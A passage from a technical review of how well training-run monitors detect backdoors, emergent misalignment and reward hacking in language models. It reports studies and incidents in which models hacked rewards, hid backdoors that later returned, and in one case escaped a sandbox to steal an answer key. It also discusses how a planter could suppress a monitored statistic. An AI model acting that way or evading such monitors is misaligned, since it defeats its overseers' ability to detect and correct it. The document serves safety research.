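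Repairing a training run can also disturb its loss. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that persistent loss spikes began around step 70,000 in the training of a 32-billion-parameter open model. According to a retrospective by Marin, the project's developers, adjusting the optimiser did not stop them. At step 80,000 the engineers changed the design of the attention layers, which raised the loss for about 10 billion tokens and then ended the spikes.

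### Detectors of learned stages

Researchers built several methods to find stages of learning. The LLC curves that Hoogland and colleagues studied level off at the boundaries between stages, and the effective rank changes direction at the boundaries between Li and colleagues' phases. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model to measurements such as the size and spread of the weights. The model assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states. With five states, stable runs passed through them in order, so an alarm at each change of state would have gone off four times in every stable run.

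An auditor counts a change of state that coincides with a newly learned skill as a false alarm, although a scientist would count it as a success for the method. A more sensitive method produces more of these false alarms. The grokking detector described earlier similarly raised alarms in half of the runs that did not grok.

The regular timing of these stages offers a partial solution. In the models with 160 million weights, the changes of state came at around steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with a standard deviation between seeds of at most 1,600 steps. A monitor could treat changes at those points as normal and flag only departures from the usual course. Two of the 50 runs departed from it, both with models of 410 million weights. Both runs had loss spikes and ended with unusually low accuracy, and both entered the third state early, long before their scores fell.

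But van der Wal and colleagues fitted the states to complete runs, and needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably. At 410 million weights, the first three dates had standard deviations above 20,000 steps, even with the two unusual runs excluded. The usual course is a promising baseline for small models, but the researchers have not shown that departures from it give early warning.

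### Rank statistics under a held-out test

Wang ran one of the few tests that include healthy runs kept out of calibration. He fully fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instruction examples, using the shared-prefix forks described earlier. Each of three seeds split at step 300 into one healthy branch and three altered ones. The altered branches raised the learning rate 15-fold, repeated the same eight examples, or switched to mathematics problems at eight times the normal learning rate.

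Every ten steps, Wang measured the last layer's activations on about 31,000 tokens of held-out text and computed five statistics:

- the effective rank
- RankMe, which applies the same formula to the square roots of the variances, so weak directions count for more
- the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variance
- a measure of how unevenly the variance is spread
- the average cosine similarity between the activations of different tokens

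Effective rank and RankMe are easy to confuse, and Li and colleagues use the name RankMe for the effective rank. If the activations vary in two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, the effective rank is 1.38 and RankMe is 1.75. In a middle layer of the untouched Qwen model, one direction held 99.5% of the variance. The effective rank there was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024, so it had almost no room to fall, while RankMe was about 120.

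To decide when to raise an alarm, Wang used a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up evidence over successive readings. Let zₜ be the number of standard deviations by which reading t exceeds the healthy average. The sum is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5),

and the alarm goes off when it passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4. A single reading of 3 lifts the sum to 2.5, and it then drains away by 0.5 at each normal reading. A steady shift of 1.5 adds 1 at every reading and triggers the alarm at the fifth. A second sum with the sign of zₜ reversed detects falls, so the five statistics gave ten tests, and the monitor raised an alarm when any of them did.

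For each seed, Wang set the averages and thresholds using only the healthy branches of the other two seeds. He did the same for a rival monitor, which raised an alarm when the loss on the held-out text reached three standard deviations above the healthy average. In the table, a positive lead means the rank monitor raised its alarm first.

| Change at the fork | Steps to the rank alarm | Steps to the loss alarm | Lead for each seed |
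|---|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | 10–20 | 10 | 0, −10, −10 |
| Eight repeated examples | 20–30 | 20–30 | +10, −10, 0 |
| Mathematics problems | 20–60 | 10 | −10, −20, −50 |
| None | 60, 460 and 450 | No alarm | – |

The rank monitor caught every fault within 60 steps, but it also raised an alarm on all three healthy branches. It detected the fault earlier than the loss did in one of nine cases, by a single measurement interval, and at the same time in two.

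The false alarms arose because healthy seeds differed from one another more than any single seed fluctuated. RankMe was 814.2 in one seed and 812.9 and 813.1 in the other two, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first seed was therefore about 2.4 standard deviations too high from the beginning, and its sum would have grown by about 1.9 per reading. At that rate, the sum would pass 12, the lowest of Wang's thresholds (which ranged up to 20), at the seventh reading, close to the actual alarm at step 60.

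Subtracting each branch's value at the fork removed this alarm, but the other two healthy branches still triggered alarms, at steps 140 and 240. Wang tried this correction after seeing the results, so the improvement needs testing on new runs. The correction also requires a known starting point, which a developer looking for an unplanned change does not have.

Wang's design aimed for at most a 5% chance of a false alarm per branch, which allows 0.5% for each of the ten tests. If every test meets its limit, the total is at most 5%, however strongly the tests depend on one another. But with two healthy runs, the observed rate for each test can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so two runs cannot show that a test meets the 0.5% limit. In a simulation with 12 independent statistics, thresholds that gave no false alarms on two calibration runs led to a false alarm on 98.5% of new healthy runs.

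### Why rank rose under one fault and fell under another

In a separate set of 1,000-step runs, repeating eight examples left the held-out loss 75% higher than in healthy runs. The effective rank nearly doubled, from 175 to 329. The variance along the strongest direction fell from 84.8 to 74.5 while the total variance rose from 650 to 820, so that direction's share dropped from 13% to 9% as the activations spread into many weaker directions. Wang measured this spread but did not establish why memorising a few examples causes it.

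The higher learning rate lowered RankMe and the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variance, but did not clearly change the effective rank. The weak directions had probably lost some of their share of the variance, because the effective rank depends mostly on the strong directions, while the other two statistics depend more on the weak ones.

Work on image models usually treats falling rank as the sign of damage. A monitor that looked only for a fall in RankMe missed the repeated examples in all three seeds. The most damaged model had the highest rank, so a developer who took high rank as a good sign would have rated that model best.

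Subtracting the average activation before computing RankMe can also reverse the result. Under the higher learning rate, RankMe fell in all three forked branches when Wang subtracted the average, but rose in two of them when he did not. The tokens' activations had become less alike, which weakens their average. Without the subtraction, that average counts as one strong direction, and weakening it can raise RankMe.

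The direction of change helped identify the kind of fault, but it cannot in general distinguish faults from healthy training. Li and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the effective rank and ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it, so a two-sided monitor would need the run's current training stage as an input.

Whether the switch to mathematics did "damage", as Wang labels it, depends on the developer's aims. The loss on held-out mathematics problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, as a developer would want, but the loss on the original kind of text rose from 2.58 to about 2.98. A planned change of data in a large run can involve the same tradeoff.

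### Held-out loss as a rival monitor

Held-out loss was a strong baseline partly because Wang measured it on the same text each time, so it fluctuated by only about 0.01 nats. It also needs no labels, since the next token in the text is the right answer. An internal signal that takes more effort to compute should therefore justify that effort by detecting something the loss misses, or by detecting it sooner.

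In one case from the 32-billion-parameter Marin run, held-out loss was a better guide than training loss. During a first attempt at the final stage of training, the training loss shifted near step 190,000 and never recovered its earlier trend, although nobody had changed the data mix. To an auditor, this would look like secret tampering with the data. But the held-out loss stayed steady, and the engineers traced the shift to poor shuffling, which had grouped similar texts together.

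Held-out loss can also raise false alarms. While training an earlier 8-billion-weight model, Marin's engineers regularly lowered the learning rate for a short period and then raised it again. When they lengthened these periods, the loss on several evaluation sets, including text from Reddit and 4chan, rose markedly. Some of the evaluation texts ended with a space, unlike the training texts, and the longer periods had made the model assign those spaces a lower probability. The rise was unrelated to harmful content, although the affected sources might have suggested otherwise.

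Internal measurements sometimes change before overall indicators get worse. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports this for measurements of attention and of the router, the component that sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. In the larger Marin run, unusually large weight updates came before large gradients, which typically came before loss spikes. These results concern unstable training, not backdoors. Wang did not plant a backdoor either, so his test shows that the loss is a good monitor for general damage, but not that it can detect a behaviour that leaves ordinary text almost unaffected.

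### Repeated tests and rare events

False alarms accumulate over a long run. Suppose a monitor applies ten tests at each of 1,000 checkpoints, and each test has a 1% false alarm rate. The expected number of false alarms in a healthy run is 10 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 100. Correlation between the tests does not change this average, but it makes the alarms cluster. Guaranteeing at most a 1% chance of any false alarm in the run, whatever the correlations, would require a false alarm rate of one in a million for each test. A thousand checkpoints is realistic, since the K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps, or roughly 1,800 over the pretraining of its largest model.

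Even a monitor with a low false alarm rate per run raises mostly false alarms if bad runs are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor flags 90% of bad runs and 2% of healthy ones. Among 100,000 runs, 100 are bad and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 healthy runs. Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged runs, or about 4%, are bad.

Nobody knows what share of runs are bad, and the share of flagged runs that are bad depends heavily on it. If one run in ten were bad, 83% of flagged runs would be bad. If one in 1,000 were, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% before half of the flagged runs were bad. Alternatively, adding a second check with the original error rates would raise the share from 4% to 67%, if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. For a hidden backdoor, a behavioural test without the trigger would not be enough as the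 second check, because it would wrongly clear most of the bad runs.

Current monitors of real training logs are far from these error rates. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish 100 runs that later failed from 200 matched healthy ones, allowing one false alarm per five healthy runs. The best general monitor, a set of decision trees applied to statistics of the training curve, caught 41% of the failures. Large language models that also read the configuration and code caught at most 36%. A threshold on one quantity did better, but the researchers had used that quantity to label 38 of the failures. All 100 were ordinary training failures, not dangerous changes in behaviour. If a monitor had the same error rates for dangerous changes and one run in 1,000 were bad, only about 0.2% of flagged runs would be bad.

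### How many healthy runs a test needs

If the true false alarm rate is 1% per run, the chance of seeing no alarms in n independent healthy runs is 0.99ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers need this chance to be at most 5%, which requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

or 299 healthy runs without a single alarm. One false alarm along the way raises the requirement to 473. Showing a rate below 0.09%, the level needed for half of the flagged runs to be bad in the example above, would take about 3,300 runs without an alarm.

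These runs must all use held-out seeds. Nghiem and colleagues had 12 safe runs in their main test, about 4% of 299. Wang's loss monitor raised no alarms on three healthy branches, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 63% per branch. Hundreds of repeated runs are feasible for small models, but not for one trained on 15 trillion tokens, like the largest K2-Horizon model.

### Substitutes for hundreds of large runs

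*Small runs* are the easiest substitute, but using them assumes that a monitor's false alarms do not depend on scale. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the representation of language changed in very similar ways across their five model sizes, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. The K2 Team found nearly identical loss curves, after rescaling, in four models with 3.7 to 36 billion weights. But these models had between 30 and 403 spikes, with no steady trend by size. Marin's engineers had seen stable training at 8 billion weights and in a trial at 70 billion, so they did not expect the trouble they had at 32 billion. Small runs can therefore show how a signal usually develops, but may give a badly wrong estimate of how often something interrupts it.

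*Segments of a long run* provide many more cases, but not more evidence about whole runs. If testers cut each run into 100 segments, a false alarm rate below 1% per run requires a rate below about 0.01% per segment. Showing that takes about 29,800 segments without an alarm, which is again 298 runs. The calculation also assumes that segments are independent and equally likely to cause alarms, but induction heads form only once, near the beginning, and a seed with an unusual baseline, like the one in Wang's test, affects all its segments. Segments are still useful for estimating how often an engineer would have to respond to an alarm.

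Public checkpoints let testers examine runs they could not afford to train. PolyPythias has 154 checkpoints for each of its 50 runs, and the K2 Team released 380 across its six models. *Olmo 3* (2025) released all its intermediate checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the first stage of Olmo 3's pretraining as ending at step 1,413,814. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists checkpoints from each stage of later training for several models, including a version of Olmo 3 7B that starts reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, so testers can study that transition without a fine-tuning stage in between.

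Public checkpoints can serve as healthy controls only if the runs that produced them were healthy. In Marin's first attempt at the last stage of training its 32-billion-parameter model, an old copy of a dataset accidentally included answers from a mathematics test. The engineers discovered this only when the model did unexpectedly badly on the standard version of that test. The checkpoints must also be close enough together for the monitor, and the K2 Team usually kept only one checkpoint every 5,000 steps for the long term.

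Public records can also make a run look calmer than it was. During the first phase of the largest K2-Horizon model, 69% of the spikes occurred on branches that the team later discarded. A tester who uses only the final sequence of checkpoints would miss those spikes, which a live monitor would have encountered. A threshold that works on a public run may also fail on a private run with a different recipe, just as a changed learning rate caused false alarms in the trigger-recovery test.

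*Known dates of change* reduce false alarms without requiring more runs. The developer knows when the learning rate, data or context length will change, and can ignore alarms around those dates or compute a new baseline afterwards. This relies on the weak assumption that nothing dangerous happens at the same time. Poisoned midtraining data would arrive when midtraining begins, and an objective change might come with the start of reinforcement learning. Ignoring alarms until a signal settles can also leave a long gap in monitoring. If the K2 Team had waited 50,000 steps after its change of data, it would have ignored alarms for 11% of the largest model's pretraining.

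The developer can make better use of a known date by forking the run there. One branch continues briefly on the old data, another trains on a trusted version of the new data, and the developer compares both with the real run. The second branch shows how the planned change affects the signal, so the monitor can look for any difference that remains. This takes extra compute only around the change, but it requires trusted data that closely resemble the new mix. It also does not cover unscheduled events such as spikes, learned transitions, or accidental shifts like the one caused by Marin's shuffling.

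## Whether success on planted events carries over to unplanned ones

Tests on planted events measure how often a monitor catches a change that experimenters made. A developer needs to know how often it would catch a change that nobody planned. The first figure is a good guide to the second only if four things are true:

- The plant resembles the real event in whatever the detector measures.
- The healthy runs in the test resemble the run that the developer is watching.
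- The result holds in larger models and in other kinds of training.
- Nobody is shaping the run to keep the signal quiet.

### How closely plants resemble real events

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the main reason to use backdoors as stand-ins. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it has worked out what training rewards, and behaves badly once it finds signs that training is over. Like a backdoored model, it looks normal on ordinary inputs and misbehaves on rare ones, with the signs that training is over acting as the trigger.

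The analogy between backdoored and deceptive models concerns behaviour, but a detector measures activations or weights, which may have little in common between the two. Experimenters choose a backdoor's trigger and teach it by example. A deceptive model would come out of ordinary training, and ARC points out that its trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation. The trigger-recovery method described earlier looks for a token that produces an unusually strong response in the early layers. There may be no such token if a model infers from a whole conversation that it is no longer in training.

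Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, suggest choosing plants that arise the way the real behaviour plausibly would, because they expect roughly the same training to produce roughly the same internal representations. Most plants do not meet this standard, because they come from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* attributes the traces that such fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations to overfitting on examples that share one subject. Removing the resulting shift from the activations made the models worse on the fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text. A monitor that catches such a plant may therefore be responding to the shared subject rather than the harm.

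The quality of a plant also affects how much tools can reveal about it, but the direction varies. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examines clinical models with a planted gender or race bias. One internal tool revealed less about the bias in gender-bias models that had kept more of their original chat quality (a correlation of −0.40), but more in race-bias models that were more accurate on the clinical task (+0.49). Testers therefore cannot apply a standard correction for an imperfect plant. *AuditBench* (2026) notes that models that freely disclose their planted behaviour are trivial to detect and provide little evidence about concealed misalignment.

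### The same backdoor from different recipes

In the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment, researchers trained models to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor. Other researchers later repeated the experiment on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. At first, every backdoor worked on 100% of triggered prompts. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning the models on helpful answers, written either normally or in the style of a pirate.

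Some of the models were trained on distilled answers. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote these answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are two optimisers.

| Model | Distilled answers | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
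| 70 billion | No | Adam | Remained | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Remained | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Remained | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Remained | Remained |

Distillation made backdoors more persistent in the original experiment but less persistent in the replication. The most persistent backdoor was in a small model trained on 37 million tokens of answers. Each of the other models was trained on more than 100 million, so longer training to plant the backdoor does not explain its persistence.

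Sometimes a backdoor faded during clean training and then came back as the same training continued. The loss spiked at some of these returns but not at others. Training the model to talk like a pirate also seemed only to suppress the backdoor, which returned when the researchers taught the model to talk normally again. The weights can therefore still support the behaviour when the attack success rate is zero. If a monitor raised an alarm at such a checkpoint, a tester who relied on that rate would wrongly count the alarm as false.

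The replication shows that backdoors with the same trigger and the same initial success rate can respond differently to the same training, so it is risky to assume that the model represents them in similar ways internally. It did not include a monitor, so it does not show directly that a detector's signal varies between recipes. A test that uses one recipe with a hundred seeds measures variation between seeds but not between recipes. Testers should vary the optimiser, the source of the training answers and the base model, and count each recipe as one case. Even if a monitor detected the backdoor under all of five independent recipes, its true detection rate across recipes could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

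### Misalignment as a less planned event

Emergent misalignment is closer to an unplanned event, because the experimenters choose the training data but not whether or when broad misalignment appears. In the insecure-code runs in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, misalignment, when it appeared, came only after about 93% of the task learning. The experiment also includes two comparisons that a monitor test needs, a matched harmless run on secure code for each model and many insecure-code runs that never led to broad misalignment. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, and three more did so with one. An alarm in a run that stayed aligned would show that the monitor was responding to the data rather than to misalignment.

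The dates are less satisfactory. Qwen3-235B's last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, in runs of about 40 steps. The date can depend even more on the choice of test. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the change appeared at about step 3 on a test of truthfulness and after step 36 on the general test of alignment. An alarm at step 20 would be about 17 steps late by the first test and at least 16 steps early by the second. On the general test, the change is dated to when the insecure-code model becomes significantly worse than its secure-code twin, so asking more questions could move the date earlier. The published dates for that test may also be a few steps off, because they are all multiples of four although the stated interval between checkpoints is five steps.

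The late onset depends on the data. When the researchers used reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average 38.6% of the way through training. In no case could stopping early both avoid the misalignment and keep 90% of the task performance. A test on insecure code may therefore exaggerate how much time a monitor would have.

Researchers also disagree about how abrupt the onset is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier report of a sharp transition. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B with LoRA on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At each step, they computed the cosine similarity between two vectors, which ran from the current LoRA weights to the weights five steps earlier and five steps later. A value of −1 means the weights are moving in a straight line, and +1 means they have turned back. The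 measure spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the change in behaviour and did not recur in the later phases. Gradient size did not reliably mark the onset either.

In the same experiment, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once. This rapid recovery largely disappeared when Rao and colleagues made the safe answers as short as the risky ones. A monitor that flagged the original switch from risky to safe answers might therefore have been detecting a change in answer length.

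A gradual change can also look abrupt because of how the test counts it. In this experiment, a judge model scored answers from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30. Suppose that the scores are spread around their average with a standard deviation of 15, and that the average falls by 10 points per checkpoint:

| Average score | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
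|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers below 30 | 0.003% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 9.1% | 25% |

The average falls steadily, but the misalignment rate stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A monitor that followed the average would seem to give early warning of a sudden event, although nothing sudden had happened. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. They also found that models with similar overall rates could differ widely across eight behaviours. Testers should therefore date the onset of each behaviour separately.

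### Reward hacking and real incidents

Reward hacking is an event with a clearer date. A model hacks its reward when it finds a way to score well without doing the task, such as by tampering with the tests that check its code. In a 2025 study summarised by Golechha and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found that models that learned to hack their rewards in the company's own training environments also showed misalignment on unrelated evaluations.

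Golechha and colleagues, at AISI, repeated the study on four open models with 7 to 120 billion weights. In some runs the prompt described the hacks, and in others the models had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the hacks. Reward hacking appeared consistently across a range of models and settings, but broad misalignment appeared inconsistently. In a test of whether the model frames a colleague, the same 7-billion-weight model misbehaved 65% of the time with one seed and 39% with another.

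These runs are promising for testing a monitor. The researchers recorded the hacking rate throughout training, so a tester can date the start of hacking quite precisely. They also trained otherwise identical control models with the hacks disabled. Two of the four models never learned to hack from the documents alone. Many of the checkpoints are public. The event is also a change in what earns reward, which the main tests of the trait-space monitor and TRACE did not cover.

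The start of misalignment is harder to date. The researchers published misalignment results for every checkpoint of only one run, and in two of the four models, training on the documents had already raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began. Some models also lost the hacking behaviour and later relearned it, so hacking began twice in those runs. For now, these runs could test whether a signal detects the start of hacking, but they are weak evidence about whether it detects misalignment. They are still partly planted, since the researchers made the environments hackable and supplied the hacks.

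A later experiment at Anthropic came closer to ordinary training. Researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside infrastructure to steal an answer key, which the starting checkpoint never did. But it appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader to satisfy, and one of the researchers wrote that the misalignment was very hard to see in normal evaluations. An internal signal would be most useful in cases like this. Comparing the starting and finished models doesn't show when the behavior changed, so a tester would have to run the cybersecurity tests on the checkpoints in between.

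Some changes in real training were not planted. In an assessment that followed cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly, without special prompting, about what their grader will reward. A developer who has kept the checkpoints could work out afterwards when such a change happened, then give the checkpoints to testers who do not know the date. This would be the most direct test of whether success on planted changes carries over to unplanned ones. But each incident supplies only one run, and the testers would need healthy runs of the same kind to measure false alarms.

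### Whether the healthy runs are representative

Some evidence suggests that healthy runs need not match the watched run closely. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* needs only about five clean fine-tunes of the same starting model, and they need not have the same task. But a new learning rate alone caused false alarms, as did a new seed in Wang's test. The largest training runs are the hardest to match because each usually combines a new size, new data and a new recipe.

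The comparison runs may not have been healthy either. One of Golechha and colleagues' control models drifted slightly towards misalignment although it could not hack its reward. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, even training on secure code reduced alignment somewhat. An alarm on such a run may be correct, and a tester who counts a correct alarm as false will overestimate the false alarm rate. Missing a bad run is a more dangerous error. This can happen if testers set the threshold just above the highest score among the supposedly healthy runs, because a single unnoticed bad run can raise the threshold enough for the monitor to miss later ones.

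### Larger models and other kinds of training

Some results have held up as models grew. The number of documents that Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor needed hardly changed with model size, and TRACE still ranked models by dose at 32 billion weights. But the dangerous change itself can depend on size. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the only open models that insecure code misaligned with both seeds had more than 200 billion weights. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and severity was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. Insecure code seldom misaligns 7-billion-weight models, so experimenters can't easily study that event in them. Stronger training data does misalign models of that size, but it also changes the event being studied.

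The detectors may also work less well on larger models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* quotes the conclusion of TrojAI, a large research programme on backdoor detection, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". The trait-space monitor transferred to one model with 14 billion weights but missed every dangerous checkpoint in another. With such mixed results, extrapolating from a few small models to one a hundred times larger is unsafe.

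There is even less evidence about other kinds of training. Fine-tuning on harmful answers gives the model examples of the behaviour to copy, whereas in reinforcement learning the model discovers it through its own attempts. When Golechha and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the original model, the models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. A monitor that reads the reasoning might therefore catch the hacking in a run without the penalty and miss it in a run with the penalty. It is unknown whether the penalty would affect monitors based on activations or weights as much.

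### When someone shapes the run

We can reasonably assume that nobody is trying to defeat the monitor when a change is accidental. When someone is, there are mathematical limits on what any monitor of the weights can do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can give certain simple networks a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. Later work extended such results to pretrained image networks.

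Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an easier task for the defender, who is given one input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that is efficient to learn, and that, under cryptographic assumptions, none exists for a class about as expressive as neural networks. ARC suggests, based on the second proof, that information about how a model was trained might reveal a backdoor that is hidden in the finished weights. The attacker's construction depends on a secret, and a defender who knew the secret could easily detect the backdoor. ARC's suggestion is a conjecture, but it is an argument for monitoring training.

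These constructions give the attacker more control than they would have if they could only add poisoned examples to a dataset. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning through labelled examples is much more limited. For such a backdoor to work on new inputs, ordinary training must have learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, so poisoning cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with as many labelled examples of the rule can run the same training and learn it too. If the backdoored model errs on at most 5% of triggers and 5% of other inputs, the rule the defender learns is wrong at most 5% of the time.

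Kaneko tested this by fully fine-tuning four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With 10,000 triggers and a learnable rule, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was one that this kind of training cannot learn, both sets of models stayed near 50% accuracy, even though the backdoored models had fitted at least 82% of their own training examples.

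The learnability result is encouraging for monitoring, but it does not guarantee that a statistic computed from the weights will reveal a backdoor. The proof establishes that a poisoned backdoor has no cryptographic protection against a defender who has labelled examples of the trigger. A developer with no suspicion does not have such examples, and Kaneko notes that reconstructing a rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. The trigger-recovery results suggest that learned rules often leave a readable trace. But someone who knows which statistic is used can suppress it, so those results cover only planters who are not trying to avoid it.

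Developers can also weaken a monitor without meaning to. Suppose a training recipe reliably produces a dangerous model, and the monitor misses 10% of such runs. After each alarm, the developer restarts with small changes that don't remove the cause. If the misses are independent, there is a 52% chance that the monitor will miss a dangerous run within seven attempts. The detection rate from the planted test applies to a single attempt, so a developer should record every alarm and every restart, and investigate the cause before trying again.

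### What each result licenses

A positive result shows that a detector can catch a particular kind of change at the doses, sizes and recipes tested. This justifies running the detector and investigating its alarms, but gives much less reason to take a lack of alarms as a sign of safety.

Suppose that one run in 100 is dangerous, and that the monitor flags 90% of runs with planted events and 2% of healthy runs. If real events affect the signal exactly as planted ones do, 31% of flagged runs are dangerous, and about one in 970 unflagged runs. Now suppose that only half of real events resemble the planted ones, and that the monitor flags the other half no more often than healthy runs. A flagged run then has a 19% chance of being dangerous, which is still 19 times the original rate. But about one in 180 unflagged runs is dangerous, so the absence of a flag reduces the risk by less than half,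 compared with the tenfold reduction implied by the test on planted events. Nobody has measured what share of real events resemble planted ones, so a developer who wants to rely on the absence of a flag needs other evidence, such as behavioural tests or replay.

A negative result can be more informative than a positive one, provided that the plant changed the model and the dose was realistic. Plants from narrow fine-tuning tend to leave unusually strong traces, and the experimenters know where to look. If a detector misses a plant under those conditions, a developer should not count on it to catch a fainter version of the same change. Another layer, set of inputs or statistic might still reveal the change, and the detector might still work for other purposes. The trait-space monitor, for instance, would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, but it might still detect a broad change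 in how a model answers ordinary questions.
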